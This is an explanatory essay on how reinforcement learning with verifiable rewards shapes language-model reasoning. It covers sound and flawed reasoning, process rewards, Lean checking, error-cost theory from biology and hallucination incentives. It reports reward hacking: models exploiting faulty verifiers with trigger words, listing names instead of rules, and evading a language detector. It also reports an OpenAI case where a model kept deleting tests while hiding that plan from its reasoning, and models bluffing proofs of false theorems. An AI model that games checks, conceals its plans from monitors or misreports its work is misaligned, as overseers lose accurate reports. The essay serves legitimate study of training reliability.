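average advantage of a flawed attempt = −(1 − f)(p0 − p1) / standard deviation of the scores

As long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, training on average reinforces sound reasoning and discourages flawed reasoning, so sound reasoning becomes more common even though no one checks it. Wen and colleagues also expect the difference in success rates to grow during training, because the model gets better at turning sound reasoning into right answers and loses some of the associations that let flawed reasoning reach them by luck.

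How strongly training favours sound reasoning depends on the size of the gap. Suppose half of all attempts contain flawed reasoning and sound attempts succeed 90 percent of the time. The pressure against flawed reasoning is then:

| Success rate of flawed attempts | Pressure against flawed reasoning |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.31 |
| 60% | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.07 |
| 89% | 0.008 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 95% | −0.05 (training favours the flaw) |

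When flawed attempts succeed 89 percent of the time, the pressure is about 37 times weaker than when they succeed 30 percent of the time. The theorem still holds at 89 percent, but random variation in small groups could easily hide the effect.

The theorem also treats all flawed reasoning as one category, which can hide a flaw that training rewards. Suppose half of the attempts are sound and succeed 90 percent of the time, a tenth contain Miracle Steps and succeed 95 percent of the time, and the rest contain other flaws and succeed 30 percent of the time. Flawed attempts together succeed 43 percent of the time, far less often than sound ones, so the theorem's assumption holds. But the average over all attempts is 66.5 percent, so before rescaling, Miracle Steps have an advantage of +0.285, larger than the +0.235 for sound attempts, and training would make both more common.

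Such cases may be realistic. Ren and colleagues' figures imply that Claude Opus 4.7 was right in about 43 percent of its attempts with a shortcut and 42 percent of those without one. That comparison pools different problems, while the theorem compares attempts at the same problem, and some of the shortcuts were valid. Still, it suggests that the gap in accuracy can be negligible for a strong model.

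The gap can also close because sound reasoning rarely reaches the right answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that training on outcomes can fail to teach even simple chains of steps if the starting model is poor. Correct early steps rarely lead to a reward if the model usually gets a later step wrong. Wen and colleagues accept that if their assumption fails, training may reinforce a bias from pretraining that happens to give right answers.

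### Evidence for the theorem

Wen and colleagues tested the theorem on Qwen2.5-32B, comparing the original model with a version trained with reinforcement learning. A common measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. On this measure, the original model caught up with the trained one as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's successes were right answers reached by flawed reasoning, so they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also sound.

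By that measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the original model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they came out after the original model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier problem sets, and there was no improvement on a third set, which had many physics problems.

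The researchers also followed a training run from the start. The share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise in the first few steps and kept rising, on both easy and hard problems. But late in the run, when the model answered nearly all the easy problems correctly, a substantial fraction of those answers still contained flawed reasoning. The formula predicts that reasoning improves more slowly at this stage, because a group in which every answer is right produces no update, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

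A language model with 8 billion weights judged all this reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution, combined its verdicts in three ways and checked some by hand. Even so, training may have made the writing more convincing as well as more sound. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that in over 60 percent of cases, a model grading proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme gave higher scores than the same model did with both. In the 20 cases where the scores differed most, 80 percent of the proofs were polished but had fundamental logical errors.

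Other experiments have found less improvement, or none. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies problems on which the reasoning behind a model's right answers stayed poor throughout training, even when the model practised on easier problems. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that, in tasks combining text with other material such as images, the share of attempts in which the reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 6 percent at step 60 to 19 percent at step 140 during training with an outcome reward.

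### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Whether the model needs its written reasoning helps explain these conflicting results. If a model would give the same answer whatever it wrote first, then sound and unsound text lead to the right answer equally often, so p0 − p1 is zero and an outcome reward doesn't favor sound text.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford University tested for this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). *Causal importance* is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full text. A score near zero means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it started to write. *Sufficiency* is whether a reader could get the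 answer from the reasoning alone. They removed the answer from the text and showed the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. If that model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing.

After a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights was trained on 40 tasks, including geometry, puzzles and operations on grids of numbers, the causal importance of its reasoning had fallen on 19 tasks and the sufficiency of its reasoning on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one grid task, for example, accuracy improved while the model's reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never worked out the intermediate grids.

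Yu and colleagues then trained the model again on the same tasks, this time to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the version that reasoned first scored about 5 points lower on average than the version that answered immediately. On the other tasks, reasoning first raised scores by 18 points. The model had apparently learned many of the tasks without using its reasoning.

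This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' results. A competition problem usually requires a long calculation that the network can't do in a single pass, so the reasoning it writes out affects whether it gets the right answer. Many of the Stanford tasks evidently didn't require such a calculation, at least once the model had been trained on them.

It isn't a flaw for a model's written reasoning to have little effect on its answer, just as it isn't a flaw to know 7 × 8 without working it out. But the text is then poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. The text can also leave out part of the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that wrote a wrong step and then carried on as if they had corrected it, without mentioning any correction. Training may also improve a model's answers without changing how it handles errors internally. *RLVR Sharpens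 the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves arithmetic by changing what the model outputs, without reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors.

The first of two remedies Yu and colleagues tried was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both fallen close to zero, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain solutions as if to a student, then trained the small model to imitate the explanations without the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 with none, and sufficiency at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 30 percent with no examples to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets. This suggests that the model had been unable to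 reason usefully on these tasks, because it had rarely produced any useful reasoning for the reward to reinforce.

The alternative was to add one of the measures to the reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removed any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. But on tasks where the model started with almost no right answers, the extra rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy.

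### Vestigial reasoning

Why would a model keep writing reasoning that it doesn't use? The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares such text to vestigial organs, which persist in a species after they have lost their function. Training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, so text that merely accompanied right answers becomes more common along with whatever produced them. Later the model may learn to produce the answer directly. The text then stops mattering, but nothing penalises it. (Biologists know a similar effect as *hitchhiking*, in which a useless gene variant spreads because it sits next to a helpful one.)

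The post illustrates this with a model that approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, its decisions matched the rule 99.5 percent of the time. When Andy Arditi made the model decide without writing out its reasoning, its decisions still matched the rule 73.6 percent of the time, or 81.3 percent if the instructions no longer asked for reasoning. The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

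That may be too generous to the hypothesis. If guessing matches the rule half the time, the model kept only between half and two thirds of its gain over guessing. The rest of the gain may have depended on the text, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the format.

The post's account also explains how misleading reasoning can spread. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose income is *less* than their spending. An untrained model that discusses income will nearly always treat a surplus as a good sign and so get the decision wrong. It does better when it ignores income and discusses something irrelevant, such as the applicant's master's degree. Reward therefore makes irrelevant reasoning more common early in training, and the model can keep using it after learning the real rule.

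A commenter objected that a small penalty for length would probably remove most vestigial reasoning, and the post's author agreed. The penalty would work against useless text much as natural selection can shrink an organ that takes energy to maintain. But the author advises against it because it would also encourage a model to compress its reasoning in ways that people can't read.

### Rewarding the steps

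Process rewards address this problem by making the score depend on the reasoning. Mang and colleagues built one from *rubrics*, which are lists of what a sound solution to a particular problem must contain. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a rubric for each training problem that targeted the six kinds of flaw. A rubric might require the solver to check that a quantity isn't zero before dividing by it, while allowing any valid method. They then trained a smaller model to score solutions against these rubrics from 0 to 10, and used this score in place of the outcome reward.

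The change in pressure can be large. In the earlier example of a model that divides by x in seven attempts out of ten, the pressure against the habit was about 0.004. If a rubric deducts three of the ten points for each unchecked division, the habit lowers the score by 0.3 on nearly every problem. The pressure is then 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.06, fifteen times as much.

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an outcome reward and, separately, with rubrics. They compared the results using *verified Pass@1024*, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts is both right and soundly reasoned. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7 percent with the outcome reward and 62.6 percent with rubrics. Ordinary Pass@1024, which ignores the reasoning, was also higher with rubrics, at about 84 percent compared with 58. So the rubrics helped the model find more right answers as well as justify them, but the rubric-trained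 model still scored 21 points lower when its reasoning had to be sound.

The mix of flaws changed too. Miracle Steps fell by 71 percent, from 175 cases to 50. Neglected preconditions, the category that includes careless division by x, fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions fell from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute that rise to longer solutions, which have more steps where errors can occur.

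In this experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that the smaller model learned from and judged the final solutions. Mang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human annotators and found close agreement and no bias towards the model trained with rubrics. But they couldn't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from a much stronger model.

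### What step scores miss

A process reward can only discourage the bad reasoning it recognises, and it often recognises it poorly. Mang and colleagues tested an existing *process reward model*, a network trained to rate each step of a solution. It detected right answers reached by flawed reasoning with an F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.69 for their rubric model. Of the solutions that the rubric model gave 10 out of 10, 17.6 percent still contained flawed reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* found that a process reward model did little to reduce contradictions between reasoning and answer. A reward based on ranking the attempts in a group against one another worked better.

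Factual questions are harder still. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that reads that *1984* came out in 1949 and concludes that George Orwell wrote it that year, when he wrote it in 1948. Their standard process reward model detected incorrect sentences with an F1 of only 0.32. Their best version reached 0.34 by first comparing each sentence with the documents and then reasoning about whether it is true. Training with that kind of reward model still made a model's answers noticeably more accurate, so even a weak detector can be useful.

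Checking steps one at a time can also misjudge the argument as a whole. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on their solutions, it flagged 53 percent of the honest ones for small slips. It also passed 14.7 percent of those that took a shortcut, because a shortcut such as a numerical search can be correct at every line. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes a different failure, in which a grader gave almost no credit to solutions that began with a wrong approach, abandoned it and then gave a correct proof. Training a model on that grader's scores would discourage it from noticing its mistakes. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step-by-step feedback can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long.

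A model may also learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing what it does. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When training penalised it for writing about this plan, it stopped mentioning the plan and produced long, apparently honest attempts at the problem, then deleted the tests anyway.

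### Proofs by language models

Proof tasks leave less room for lucky answers because graders mark the reasoning. Models were very bad at writing proofs in early 2025. The best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just below 5 percent on it, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena. The Open Proof Corpus, released a few months later, contains over 5,000 proofs by language models, graded by humans. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), the corpus showed that a model's accuracy on final answers was a poor guide to the quality of its proofs.

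Progress since then has been very fast. In December 2025, a system built on a DeepSeek model scored 86 percent on the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates, which would have put it among the top three human participants. On the 2026 Olympiad, GPT-5.4 scored 95 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent. Three language models graded the Olympiad solutions, and people then reviewed them. The automatic grade matched the human one for almost all solutions, but individual judges could be lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave Claude Opus 4.6 66 percent, while the human reviewers gave it 47 percent.

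Math competitions, however, don't penalize a solver for assuming that every statement it is asked to prove is true, because in competitions they all are. MathArena tests for this assumption by altering results from new research papers so that they are false, then asking models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for GPT-5.4 and less than 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 therefore claimed to prove most of the false statements, even though it could write nearly perfect Olympiad proofs.

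A formal proof rules out right answers reached by wrong reasoning. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a computer checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. But in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 could produce Lean proofs for only 17 percent of MathArena's research-level statements.

### A checker that filters and a checker that trains

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes MathArena's research-level test, in which a model submits a proof and Lean accepts or rejects it. An accepted proof is valid even if the model had many bad ideas along the way, and nobody has to trust the model's account of how it found the proof. A human expert only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original theorem.

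Using Lean's verdict only to filter a model's proofs doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps any unsound habits it had. The filter doesn't remove needless steps either, because Lean checks whether each step is valid, not whether the proof needs it.

The same program can train a model if its verdicts become part of the reward. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic problems that ask whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given some premises. The model has to write a separate case for each of the three answers, with a Lean proof for "true" and for "false". The reward for the final answer applies to the whole text. Each case also gets its own reward, which applies only to the tokens in that case. A valid proof can therefore earn credit even when the model then chooses the wrong answer, which isn't possible with an outcome reward alone.

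VeriLogic also uses Lean to check proofs after training. If Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error messages and can make up to three repairs, with no change to its weights. Across three small models, the full method beat the best alternatives by an average of 1.8 to 6.4 percent. Tests that removed individual components indicated that both the training rewards and the repairs helped.

The premises must be translated into Lean correctly, because Lean will certify a valid proof even if it starts from a mistranslated premise. The argument for an "undetermined" verdict gets no formal check. The model has to explain why the premises don't settle the question, and the explanation is rewarded if it reaches the right verdict and fits with the rest of the answer, so a bad explanation can still earn the reward.

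## Errors that earn reward

Most of the flaws described so far survive because they lower the score only slightly or because the answer is still right. Others score higher than the sound alternative (p1 exceeds p0), so selection makes them more common. This can happen when one kind of mistake is penalized much more heavily than another, because a model can then score higher by making many minor mistakes to avoid a few heavily penalized ones. It can also happen when the verifier is wrong.

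### Fleeing from nothing

A rustle in the grass might be a predator or the wind. An animal that runs from the wind has made a *false alarm* and wasted some energy, while one that ignores a predator has made a *miss* and may die. According to *error management theory*, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle helped to develop, natural selection favours a bias towards the less harmful mistake. In *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease*, Gassen, Nowak and colleagues (2021) repeat the usual comparison with a smoke detector, which sometimes goes off for burnt toast but rarely misses a fire.

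*Signal detection theory* quantifies this trade-off. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, model a prey animal that receives a cue of varying strength. The cue's strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 when no predator is near, or y when one is. The animal flees if the cue is stronger than a threshold, t. Its *discrimination*, y, measures how well its senses tell predators from wind. An unbiased threshold lies halfway between the two means, so the animal's *bias* is t − y/2. An animal with a negative bias flees on weak evidence.

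Lowering the threshold trades misses for false alarms. Better senses reduce both, but each extra unit of discrimination costs an amount of fitness, k. Let M be the fitness lost in a miss multiplied by the chance that a predator is near, and let F be the fitness lost in a false alarm multiplied by the chance that none is. In Turner and colleagues' equations, evolution comes to rest when:

F × φ(t) = M × φ(y − t) = k

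Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a given distance from its centre. Solving for the two traits gives:

bias = ½ × [D(F) − D(M)]

discrimination = D(F) + D(M)

The function D(c) = √(2 ln(c / (k√(2π)))) rises with cost, but more and more slowly. Bias depends on the difference between the two transformed costs, and discrimination depends on their sum. When predators are deadlier, the animal is quicker to flee, but it also has better senses.

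In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a predator is present 25 percent of the time, a miss reduces fitness by 40 units, a false alarm reduces it by 6.67, and k is 1. M is then 10 and F is about 5, which gives a discrimination of 2.84 and a bias of −0.24. The animal flees 12 percent of the time when no predator is present and misses 5 percent of predators. An unbiased animal with equally good senses would make each mistake 7.8 percent of the time. Its overall error rate would be 7.8 percent instead of 10.2, but it would lose more fitness, 1.17 units on average instead of 1.08.

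If missing a predator became twice as harmful, the best-adapted animal would still flee from nothing 12 percent of the time but would miss only 2 percent of predators, because better senses would now be worth having. If its senses couldn't improve, it could only become more biased toward fleeing, and it would flee from nothing 18 percent of the time and miss 3 percent of predators.

At the extreme, an animal can do without the information. Turner and colleagues give the example of a jellyfish that can't detect predators and swims briskly all the time. When needless swimming does little enough harm, this works better than maintaining senses that sometimes fail.

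### Biased choices and biased beliefs

An animal that flees from one in eight harmless rustles doesn't have to believe a predator is there. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) illustrates the difference between acting as if something is true and believing it with a gamble that has a 1 percent chance of winning $10,000 and a 99 percent chance of losing a dollar. Anyone who accepts will almost certainly lose a dollar, but accepting is the right choice because the gamble is worth about $99 on average, and it doesn't require any false belief.

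Natural selection acts on what an animal does, so it can make an animal quick to flee in two ways. The animal may judge the odds of a predator accurately and flee even when they are low, or it may overestimate them. Only the overestimate is a reasoning flaw. The difference matters when the consequences of fleeing or staying change, because an animal that knows the true odds can adjust to the change, while one that overestimates them will keep getting them wrong.

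Efferson and colleagues tested the two explanations on 670 people in Zurich. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue, knowing that red had a probability of one third. Each saw a private clue that was right 60 percent of the time. In some sessions both mistakes cost 6 Swiss francs, and in others missing a red state cost 12. The unequal costs raised the share of red guesses from 16.9 to 58.8 percent.

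A good gambler would respond in roughly the same way. Even after a red clue, the chance of red is only 43 percent, so someone relying only on the clue should always guess blue if both mistakes carry the same penalty. If the penalty for missing red is twice as large, red is the better guess whenever its chance is above a third, so the same person should guess red after every red clue.

The researchers also looked for an evolved bias by telling some participants that "we" would reward or punish them if the state was red. They hoped this wording would activate a supposed tendency to see hidden agents behind events, which might have protected our ancestors from enemies. The wording had no detectable effect, but it may have been too weak, so the experiment is better evidence that present costs matter than that the evolved bias doesn't exist.

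Efferson and colleagues also modelled people who choose in turn, each learning from a private clue and from earlier choices. Some unknowingly misread their clues in favour of one state of the world. A strong bias can drive the group's beliefs steadily away from the truth. A weaker bias stops beliefs from settling on the truth, but under most conditions they still move towards it.

### Overconfidence

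Some errors do more harm than others, which might also explain why people overestimate themselves. Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modelled individuals competing for resources and found that overconfidence can raise an individual's fitness if the resources are valuable enough compared with what individuals lose by fighting over them. In the model, populations tend to become overconfident, and unbiased self-assessment is stable only under limited conditions. Gassen and colleagues add that the model predicts the most overconfidence where uncertainty is greatest.

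Suppose that the winner of a fight gets food worth 10 units, each animal suffers 2 units of harm whether it wins or loses, and animals fight only when they think they will probably win. Fighting is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of winning is above 20 percent, so an animal that overestimates its chances will take many worthwhile fights that a realistic animal would avoid. Overconfidence is useful here because it makes up for a poor decision rule. An animal that weighed the harm against the food correctly could do at least as well with accurate beliefs.

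Gassen and colleagues relay several objections from the philosopher Anneli Jefferson to explaining optimism this way. Optimism about health can be deadly, and it can make people complacent. One study found that smokers who were unrealistically optimistic about lung cancer were less likely to have a plan to quit. Mood and access to information also change how optimistic people are, which a simple comparison of harms doesn't explain. Supporters can reply that harmful optimism is an evolutionary mismatch, since heart disease and statistics about it are new. This reply may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since both helpful and harmful optimism then seem to fit it.

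### Guessing on a test

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models make up plausible falsehoods, called *hallucinations*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

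Pretraining would produce some of these errors even if the training text were entirely true. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't memorised it can't tell the right date from the 364 others. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements should be at least about twice the error rate someone would get by using its probabilities to sort true statements from false ones. They expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday questions if 20 percent of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once.

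Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but the usual scoring works against this. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0

Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average, so the model should never abstain. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, the expected score for answering becomes p − c(1 − p), and answering pays only when:

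p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. The threshold rises to 75 percent for a penalty of three points and 90 percent for a penalty of nine.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets a quarter of them right. If wrong answers aren't penalized, the model that guesses scores 70 and the one that abstains scores 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the model that guesses scores only 40. Developers who choose the model with the higher score will therefore choose a different one depending on the penalty.

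The same arithmetic applies within a round of reinforcement learning. Suppose a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. Out of eight attempts at a hard question, four say "I don't know" and four guess, one of them correctly. The group's average score is 0.125 and the guesses average 0.25. An attempt's advantage, before rescaling, is its score minus the group's average, so guessing has an average advantage of +0.125 and abstaining has −0.125. Training therefore makes guessing more common. If wrong answers lose one point, guessing has an average advantage of −0.25 and abstaining has +0.25, so training makes abstaining more common.

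When scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, which signal detection calls false alarms, a model loses nothing by always answering and has no incentive to learn which of its answers are reliable. It may have that information anyway, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity helps predict whether their answers are right.

Guessing isn't a reasoning flaw on a test that rewards it, but it becomes one when the model treats the guess as something it knows, or presents it that way to a person for whom a wrong answer is worse than none. Scoring is also only part of the explanation for hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues note that several kinds of training on human or AI feedback have reduced them, and their argument about scoring rests on incentives rather than on a comparison of models trained with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

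They recommend changing how the most prominent tests are scored instead of adding new tests for hallucination, because developers would still optimise for the prominent ones. Two months later, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) found that eight widely cited tests, including GPQA and SWE-bench, still gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Some newer tests, such as MathArena's false theorems, do penalise bluffing. GPT-5.5 bluffed on the false theorems much less often than GPT-5.4, though that doesn't show how often either model makes up facts.

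### When the verifier makes mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative), and training then rewards the wrong answer or fails to reward the right one. Natural selection has no answer key that could be wrong, since an animal that escapes a predator by a foolish method has still escaped.

Checkers commonly make two errors, rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent of which were right. The checker had rejected these mostly because it mishandled formatting, notation or language. Programs that compare answers with a key tend to reject right answers. Language models acting as judges more often accept wrong ones, and researchers have got some of them to approve a response consisting only of a colon.

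Suppose first that the mistakes are random. The verifier accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, whatever they look like. An attempt that is truly right with probability p then earns reward with probability a + (1 − a − b)p. The a is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out when training compares them. The pressure against an error becomes:

pressure with random mistakes = (1 − a − b) × f(1 − f)(p0 − p1)

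If a and b are both 20 percent, the pressure before rescaling is 60 percent of its normal value but still points in the right direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which leaves only a fifth of the normal pressure. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a set of mathematics problems, while correct rewards brought it to 76 percent. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30 percent, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a model will improve.

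Mistakes that follow a pattern are different, because a model can learn the pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals, using verifiers with deliberate faults. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which got 20.6 percent of problems right before training:

| Verifier | Problems right after training |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% |
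| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The model stopped using the format that the verifier rejected, then improved as usual. This happened even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while a second model, OLMo3-7B, learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

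False positives that a model could learn to trigger did lasting damage. With the verifier that accepted approximate answers, nearly every attempt earned the reward by about step 50, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy stopped improving. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positive, the model started its answers with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. When the trigger was "python", it wrote something that looked like computer code, then gave an arbitrary number as if it were the code's output.

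The two words also affected the model's underlying ability differently. With 16 attempts at each problem, the "Certainly" model solved 90 percent of the problems at least once, almost the same as the model trained with an accurate verifier. The "python" model solved 4 percent. The broad pattern was the same in OLMo3-7B and in a model with 32 billion weights.

### Why one word does more damage than another

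Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the model already produces the rewarded behaviour and by that behaviour's conditional advantage, which they calculate from whether the answers are actually correct. Gupta and Joshi summarise the explanation as the product of the two.

The reason for multiplying them follows from the formula for pressure. Suppose a fraction f of attempts contain the trigger. These are truly right with probability q1 and the rest with probability q0, but the verifier accepts every attempt that contains the trigger. Then:

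pressure towards the trigger = f(1 − f)(1 − q0)

effect on true accuracy of a small turn of the dial = f(1 − f)(q1 − q0)

The conditional advantage of the trigger is (1 − f)(q1 − q0), so the effect on true accuracy is f times that advantage. If this product is negative, making the trigger more common lowers true accuracy. If it is positive, true accuracy rises at first, but learning slows as more attempts earn the reward automatically.

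To test this, Egashira and colleagues rewarded OLMo3-7B for various three-word phrases, one per training run. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

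The phrases "to the result" and "add the first" fit into a correct calculation, so they became more common along with right answers until learning stalled. "Reason step by" came from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model learned to solve the problems without it.

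The product therefore gives the direction in which accuracy first changes, but not its final value. It is about −0.008 for "let me verify" and about −0.017 for "reason step by", a small difference compared with the gap between 89 and 2 percent. It would explain this if the outcome depends on whether honest attempts improve before the trigger takes over. If they improve quickly, q0 approaches 1 and the trigger loses its advantage over them. If the trigger takes over first, too few honest attempts remain to improve.

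Another experiment fits this explanation. When the verifier accepted attempts containing "python" only half the time, the model didn't exploit the mistake. An attempt that contains "python" but doesn't solve the problem then scores 0.5 on average, so honest attempts score higher once they succeed more than half the time. When the verifier's acceptance rate for attempts containing "python" was 80 percent, honest attempts had to succeed more than 80 percent of the time to score higher. Qwen's accuracy began to collapse in that case but started to recover after about 100 steps.

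A model also has to produce the trigger before training can reward it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained further after pretraining, never wrote "python" during the experiment, and it learned as if the verifier were accurate.

A verifier's average accuracy can be a poor guide to how much its errors will harm training. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted approximate answers on either side of the correct one with a verifier that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results. A likely reason is that accepting errors on only one side teaches the model to estimate consistently too high or too low.

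Using an accurate verifier on one step in every ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it on one step in every two. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Lists instead of rules

Egashira and colleagues deliberately planted the mistakes in their verifiers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studies a verifier whose weakness is easier to overlook. Each problem describes some trains and lists which ones go east. The model has to find a short rule that explains this, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car", and the verifier checks whether the rule sorts the trains correctly.

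A model can pass by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on, which sorts the trains correctly but gives no general rule. Some models wrote the list in the form of a rule, for instance that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or one of several other named cars.

The researchers detected this by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Each model attempted 1,000 problems. GPT-5 relied on names in 4 of them and GPT-5 nano in 368, including 74 percent of the hardest problems. GPT-5 mini relied on names in more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting and in none at its lowest.

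The paper attributes the habit of relying on names to RLVR because none of the models presumed to lack that training showed it. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, since OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR never relied on names either. But OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, relied on them 13 times.

Better evidence comes from a direct experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the verifier that renames everything. With the ordinary verifier, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising but the other score levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed close to zero.

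The formula for pressure predicts this. A list always passes the ordinary verifier, so listing has a large advantage on hard problems, where the model seldom finds the real rule. On easy problems, attempts to find the rule nearly always pass too, so listing gains almost nothing. Renaming makes a list fail every time, which removes its advantage on every problem.

### Tests that let wrong programs through

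Software tests also accept wrong programs, but the effect on training can be much smaller. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy earned its reward by passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate set of about a hundred per task. Zhang *preregistered* the main comparison, fixing the method and the criteria for success before seeing the results.

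During training, the original tests gave out 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger set did. When the larger set of tests scored both copies on new tasks, the copy trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse. The statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

Some of the extra reward did go to real mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and judged that about 48 percent of the programs were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests didn't grow during training, or in longer runs of 800 steps with two other models, although one of those runs was too small to rule out a modest rise.

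One reason is that right and wrong programs that both pass the tests get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the wrong ones. The mistakes also had little in common. On the task that let through the most wrong programs, all 55 were different. The models already produced the same kinds of wrong output before this training, so the weak tests mostly left existing errors in place rather than teaching new ones.

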